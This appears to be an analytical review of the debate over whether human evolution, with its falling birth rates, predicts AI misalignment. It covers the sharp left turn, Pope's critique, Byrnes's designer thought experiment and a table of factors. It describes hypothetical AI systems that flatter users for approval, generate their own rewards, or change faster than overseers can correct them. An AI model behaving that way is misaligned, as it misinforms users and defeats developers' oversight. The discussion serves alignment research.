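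The choice of date can also reverse the answer, as it did with the harmful gene. Participants in the debate cite the microbes that first released large amounts of oxygen, which poisoned much of the life then on Earth. One participant calls this a catastrophe for the lineages that died out, while another calls it a dip before a great increase in diversity. A judge 70,000 years ago would have rated humans about as successful as a typical ape, and one in 1950 could have pointed to a large population that was still growing fast.

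What counts as a copy is also unclear. If people one day moved their minds into computers, they might leave no DNA behind, but some of the information in it could survive. A commenter points out that the history of life so far fits an objective of copying DNA molecules and an objective of copying the information equally well. Past results therefore cannot settle which objective selection "really" had.

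Other parts of the dispute have factual answers that don't depend on which measure of success one prefers. Humans vastly outnumber other apes, and falling death rates account for the recent growth. Few people use the means available to them to leave as many descendants as possible. In twentieth-century Sweden, people who had more children also had more descendants, at least through their great-grandchildren's generation. Whether births will recover is also a factual question, but it will take generations to answer.

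### Which claims the two sides are defending

Cannell argues against claim (c), that the human outcome has served selection's objective badly. If the objective is the number of gene copies today, he is right, even though families in rich countries are small. He also disputes claim (a), that humans do not consciously aim at fitness, though his argument doesn't require it. He mentions noblemen who cared about their bloodlines and imagines an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. Such people wanted descendants, but most of them also wanted land, honour and the favour of the gods, and would not have given all of these up for more grandchildren.

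The sperm-bank argument supports (a), and it supports claim (b), that human behaviour no longer maximizes fitness, if "maximizes" is taken in its strictest sense. Birth records such as Uppsala's are much better evidence for the more modest version of (b), and a population of eight billion does not weaken that evidence.

TekhneMakre does not need (c) either. At the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre concedes that people cannot be misaligned with evolution's values, because evolution has no preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre replaces "misaligned" with "selection-misaligned", which describes a planner that was produced by strong selection for one thing but tries to achieve something else. That is claim (a) with the history of human brains added, and it would be just as true if the population were eight million.

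## What the result can say about aligning AI

The birth records support claim (b), that human behaviour no longer maximizes fitness, at least in rich countries. Hardly anyone disputes claim (a), that humans do not consciously aim at fitness. Natural selection is therefore an example of an optimizer that produced capable minds with goals other than fitness. One example proves that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does, and nobody can rerun human evolution to find out.

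Both sides of the AI dispute agree that training a system on some objective can produce a system that pursues something else, and almost nobody thinks it always must. They disagree about how likely this is in systems more capable than people and how bad the results would be.

### How an illustration became a prediction

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used evolution mainly to illustrate inner misalignment. By 2022, other writers were using it to predict what would happen to AI. *Sharp left turn discourse: an opinionated review* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes two examples from that year, one by Soares and one by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

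Soares's version is the "sharp left turn" that Cannell set out to rebut. Our ape ancestors could not reason about fitness, so they could not have eaten or had sex for its sake. Later humans could reason about it, but they kept their old motives and used their new intelligence to serve them. Soares similarly expects that if an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields, the motives that made it behave well in training will no longer lead to good behaviour.

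Yudkowsky explains why abilities should survive such a change better than good motives do. Experience corrects false beliefs, as when an engineer with a bad theory of bridges sees a bridge fall, but it does not correct goals in the same way. Someone who would rather climb mountains than raise children is making no mistake about the world, so no experiment will prove them wrong. Natural selection does act against that preference, but only over generations. A general ability to learn therefore keeps working in new conditions, while a goal may match the training objective only in conditions like those of training. Alignment researchers summarize this as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

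Suppose developers reward an AI assistant when users approve of its answers, and it comes to pursue approval. In training it can give either a correct answer, which earns 8 points of approval, or a wrong one, which earns 2, so it gives correct answers. An assistant that cared about its users would do the same, so the developers cannot tell the two apart by their answers in training. If the assistant later finds a way of flattering users that earns 10 points but leaves them misinformed, it will switch. Its goal is the same as before, but pursuing it no longer produces what the developers wanted, much as contraception let people have sex without having children.

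The birth record only partly fits this story, because births in France and the United States began to fall before effective contraceptives existed. Something other than a new invention must have changed couples' choices. An AI system's behaviour could likewise move away from its training objective without any new technique, if changed circumstances lead it to weigh its existing goals differently.

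### Children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares used the analogy again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that using present methods to build AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, responds to the objection that humans may have ended up with something close to selection's objective, since many people want children, and that AI systems might come to care about people in a similar way.

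Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment. Suppose doctors could replace all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person would keep the same personality, become immune to every illness, and stay healthy for much longer, with no harmful side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many parents would be thrilled for their children to have this treatment. Some would hold out at first, but nearly everyone would accept it once it was cheap and reliable. People would then be raising children they loved who carried none of their genes. On this view, parents care about their children and families, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about DNA.

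This supports claim (a), but only to the extent that the guess about parents is right. Some people seem to value a genetic tie, perhaps including couples who choose fertility treatment over adoption. The supplement acknowledges that a few people may care deeply about their genes. It suggests that others who try to have as many children as possible may enjoy beating the competition, and would compete over DNA-free children instead. It also notes that most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children.

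The thought experiment is less useful for claim (c), because we cannot tell from the past whether selection's objective was copies of DNA or simply descendants. But we can ask the people who set an AI's objective whether they would accept a substitute.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a pessimistic lesson for AI. They expect that a system that cared about friendliness the way humans care about fitness would invent the equivalents, for friendliness, of birth control and DNA-free children. For example, a system that liked receiving thanks might generate endless grateful messages itself and no longer need the people who used to send them.

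### How much caring would be enough

Soares also argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Two goals that lead an agent to the same action in ordinary conditions can lead it to very different actions once it has much more power, because the best option for each goal is often an extreme one. A small mismatch in training could therefore become a large one as the AI gains power.

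Whether a little caring would be worth much depends partly on how quickly an AI's other goals run into diminishing returns. Suppose it divides its resources between people, who get a share h, and some other project, which gets the rest. It gives people a weight w of 0.1. If each extra unit adds less than the one before, so that it maximizes

w ln h + (1 − w) ln(1 − h)

the best choice is h = w, and people get a tenth of everything. If every unit is worth as much as the last, it maximizes

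w h + (1 − w)(1 − h)

and people get nothing, because any unit they receive would be worth nine times as much to the project. The parents in the economists' model of family size resemble the first kind of agent, since they spend a fixed share of their income on children. Nobody knows which kind an advanced AI would resemble. Even in the better case, the supplement's worry remains that the AI would spend its tenth on something that satisfied its own version of caring and was useless to people.

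One critic thinks Soares's reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion when applied to a copy of you that differs only in valuing coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it. By this reasoning, you and the copy would want badly different futures as soon as one of you had great power, which seems wrong. The example does show that small differences in values need not grow without limit. But the copy shares nearly all of your values, whereas Soares is describing an AI that shares only a small part of them.

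Other critics expect AI systems to learn honesty and fairness for the same reasons humans did. They argue that a mind of limited size has to pursue its ends through simpler subgoals, and that one living among other intelligent beings does better if they can trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human niceness came from, though he leaves the argument for later. He agrees with those who say that selection never wanted anything and so cannot be disappointed, but this does not reassure him, because a powerful AI might decide that human wishes are also too incoherent to count as clear goals.

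### Whether training resembles natural selection

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) gives the most detailed criticism of the analogy. Pope accepts that human values are almost entirely misaligned with inclusive fitness, so his argument does not depend on birth rates. He objects that the mismatch came from an unusual arrangement that no sensible developer would copy.

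Genes build a brain with reward circuits that make sugar pleasant and injury painful, and those rewards guide the brain's learning for a lifetime. Selection makes one small adjustment to the genes per generation, after that learning is over. Until culture developed, everything a brain had learned was also lost at death. Pope assumes conservatively that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He thinks this gap explains why human abilities grew so suddenly once people could pass on knowledge.

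AI training has no comparable gap. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than into searching over millions of small learners that they later delete. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards never mention human values, give it around a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and then let it run without supervision. He therefore thinks developers can learn little from evolution's failure.

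The most important difference for goals is that evolution doesn't supervise individuals. When a 20-year-old decides she prefers research to children, selection can't change that preference, and can only leave her genes out of the next generation. Developers who notice that a model has learned to flatter its users can retrain the same model.

Pope also denies that modern life is like releasing a trained system into new conditions. Each brain starts learning afresh, so a forager and a modern accountant are two separate training runs of the same design in different environments. The birth evidence partly supports him, since young people today grow up with different wishes from their great-grandparents'. But the Brazilian soap operas had their strongest effect on women who had grown up before the programmes reached them, so adults also change when their surroundings do. Pope can rightly reply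 that people never stop learning, but an AI system that kept learning after its release could change in the same way.

### A designer instead of evolution

Byrnes agrees with Pope that selection is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the genome with the programmers' code and a person's lifetime of learning with the training run. But he thinks a version of the worry still applies under this comparison. To show why, he imagines a minor goddess called Ev who designs humans on purpose, as programmers design AI.

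Ev gives humans a powerful learning system and a set of drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, adjusts the design until they reproduce well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, the drives still work as she built them, but people are behaving in ways she would hardly have expected. They take pills to suppress the appetite she gave them and to have sex without getting pregnant. Some now satisfy their curiosity by staying indoors and exploring video games instead of their surroundings.

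Byrnes says that Ev wanted each person to come close to maximizing their own fitness, given how everyone else behaves. By that standard, the Uppsala records would have disappointed her. He thinks it is silly to ask whether she would be pleased overall, because she is a character in a story and readers can give her any final goal that fits. He cares more that she was surprised, because AI developers might be surprised too.

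Byrnes explains the surprise by pointing out that humans can generate ideas, judge which ones make sense, and build on those that survive, all without supervision. With roughly the same brains, they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and each discovery created options that Ev had never tested. In early 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models could not yet do this to any significant degree, because they did not permanently revise what they knew when they found a mistake, but he left open that the next generation might. Once a system can, he argues, its good behaviour in earlier tests is much weaker evidence of how it will behave, just as he cannot predict what humanity will do in the next thousand years from a lifetime of watching people.

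One commenter under the review expects AI to improve gradually, which would let developers check each model before building a slightly better one. Byrnes answers that models have improved because people supplied more computing power and better data, whereas humans improved on their own. Smooth progress of the first kind is little evidence that progress of the second kind would be smooth.

He concedes that Ev was at a great disadvantage because she stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test a system before release, supervise it while it works and look inside it. He considers supervision the most important of these tools, but doubts that it will be enough once systems reach new ideas faster than people can follow them. His argument therefore depends mainly on a forecast of how much independence companies will give their systems.

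### Whether selection had a fixed target

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the argument's first premise, that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, that it can favour different ones as conditions change, and that biologists calculate fitness to find out how strongly it favours them. Some bacteria, for example, do better in some conditions by producing a poison and its antidote, and in others by saving the resources needed to make them. Sotala compares this with rewarding a Go program for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing, and then for winning again.

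Similarly, selection could disfavour a genetic tendency to have children late for centuries, then favour it once the population began to shrink. Humans may have failed to adopt selection's objective partly because selection never favoured one kind of behaviour for long. Sotala suggests that AI developers should therefore expect a more reliable match, since they can train for one explicit goal from the beginning.

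He accepts a weak form of the argument, that a system's behaviour may depart from its original objective by some unknown amount in new conditions. He rejects a strong form, that the human record shows AI swerving catastrophically by default. In his view people still act on much the same drives as their ancestors, and most still want children. The surveys support him on the desire for children, but people usually want only about two, so a drive can persist without continuing to serve the original objective.

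A critic replied that the argument needs only abstract drives, such as curiosity or altruism, rather than a single fixed target. People work out for themselves how to act on such drives. They had always hated disease, but they could not set out to eradicate smallpox until they understood it, and then their behaviour changed completely within a few generations. An AI with an abstract drive could likewise start doing something entirely new as soon as it learned how.

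Sotala answers that the eradication of smallpox is a reassuring example. If we told ancient people a story about magicians who destroyed a disease forever, they would recognize the motive and probably cheer. He thinks we would generally be pleased with a system whose drives carried over in that way. This is a fair reading of smallpox, but contraception and small families are a harder case, because our ancestors might recognize every motive involved and still be dismayed at the result.

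### Minds that already know the objective

Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured people who cared about copies of their genes. The genome probably had no simple way to build the concept in. The genome could attach rewards to sensations such as sweetness, but those rewards work badly when foods such as ice cream are available. A person who wants her children to be healthy can apply that goal to a food no ancestor ever ate by asking whether it is good for them. Goals that refer to concepts may therefore carry over to new conditions better than goals tied to sensations.

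The text that language models train on teaches them a lot about what people want. The commenter who expects gradual improvement, replying to Byrnes, gives as examples millions of anecdotes about how people felt, court judgments and thousands of books of philosophy. Some developers also train models on a written specification of how they should behave. These texts describe what a model should care about in far more detail than hunger and lust do for humans.

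Optimists add that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Few people could create a highly lethal virus, but nearly everyone has a firm opinion about whether somebody should. If training gives a model such opinions, they could guide it in situations far beyond its present abilities.

However, understanding an objective is different from pursuing it. Biologists who know what inclusive fitness is, and that donating eggs or sperm would raise it, often don't donate. This is the strongest human evidence for Soares's side, because ignorance cannot explain their choice. It is still not a close parallel to AI, because a biologist learns about fitness after selection has shaped her drives, whereas a language model can acquire its concepts of human values before developers train it to act on them. Humans therefore cannot show what happens when a mind understands the objective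 throughout the training that shapes its motives.

Byrnes says that if a model is robustly motivated to be helpful, its understanding of people will guide it well. But he asks whether that motivation would last while an independent system repeatedly changed its ideas and options, and says we cannot find out by studying present models.

### Results from trained models

Both sides have cited results from real systems, but most of these concern abilities more than goals. Pope points to meta-learning, in which an outer training process prepares a model to learn new tasks quickly in an inner one. A well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner process, but later research got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner learning. He also cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the company predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models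 that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. These results support his view that AI training lacks evolution's enormous imbalance, but they don't show what goals a model will pursue.

Pope compares eight alignment techniques with eleven improvements to models' abilities. One technique rewards models for answers that people prefer, and another has a model rewrite its own texts to fit written principles and then trains it on them. The improvements include faster training methods and ways for a model to look up documents. Pope expects almost any of the techniques to keep working after any of the improvements, with some ordinary engineering. An exception is techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because a new design could make them useless. His list is from 2023, and he predicts this compatibility rather than measuring it, though he proposes testing the techniques and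 improvements in pairs.

The evidence in this exchange that models understand people is weaker. The commenter who stresses how much models know about what people want cites Reddit users who say that Anthropic's model Claude understands what they mean despite typos and missing details. Another commenter says that Claude doesn't understand them at all.

Sotala and his critic also disagree about AlphaGo, the Go program. Sotala thinks that constant rewards for winning gave it something close to a single goal of reaching a winning position. His critic predicts that it has many separate habits, each useful in certain positions. To settle this, researchers would need better tools for examining the inside of a model. If consistent training produces separate habits even for an objective as simple as winning at Go, there is less reason to share Sotala's hope that a fixed target would produce a matching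 goal.

### What would make the analogy strong or weak

The comparison can be close in some respects and poor in others, and how close it is may change as AI systems do.

| Feature | Humans under selection | Stronger analogy if | Weaker analogy if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Only between generations | Systems change faster than developers can check them | Developers notice bad behaviour and retrain the same system |
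| Knowledge of the objective | None while the main drives evolved | Motives form before the system understands what people want | Training ties motives to concepts the system already has |
| Stability of the objective | What selection favoured kept changing | Rewards conflict or change between tasks | Developers reward one thing consistently |
| New options | People invented options that selection had never tested | Systems invent their own and use them freely | People review new options first |
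| Learning outside the designer's control | Nearly all of it | Systems keep learning alone after release | Supervised training does most of the work |
| Learning from others | Habits spread between people who were not related | Models learn from the outputs of other models | People choose and check the training data |

The most important question for aligning AI is probably whether developers can correct a system faster than it changes. Selection has been too slow to stop human births from falling. Developers can correct a model far more quickly than that, but a system that learned and acted on its own could also change far more quickly than a human population.

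Developers also have to recognize what needs correcting. Selection doesn't, since a family line with fewer descendants shrinks whatever its motives. In the assistant example, no test within the old set of options could have revealed that the system was pursuing approval. A developer who relies on users' ratings could keep rewarding a flattering system, because flattery raises the ratings. Quick correction therefore weakens the analogy only if the signal guiding it tracks what developers want better than the system's own proxy does.

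An AI system's knowledge of its objective could weaken the analogy about as much, but the human case offers no evidence either way. A useful experiment would train a system that already understood what its developers wanted, then give it a new way to score well without doing what they wanted. If such systems still did what the developers wanted, the example of the biologist would lose most of its relevance to AI. If they regularly took the new option, understanding the objective would have done as little to keep them aligned with it as it has for people.

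Learning from others has received less attention in this dispute, though demography has the most to add on it, because small-family habits can spread between people even though they lower births. Pope thinks it is riskier for AI systems to refine their own training data than to help with other AI research, because feedback loops could move them away from human values. He still thinks the risk is manageable, partly because training a model to act in a certain way mostly makes it act similarly in similar situations. But even if developers trained against a bad habit in each model, it could become common if it spread between models faster than they removed it.
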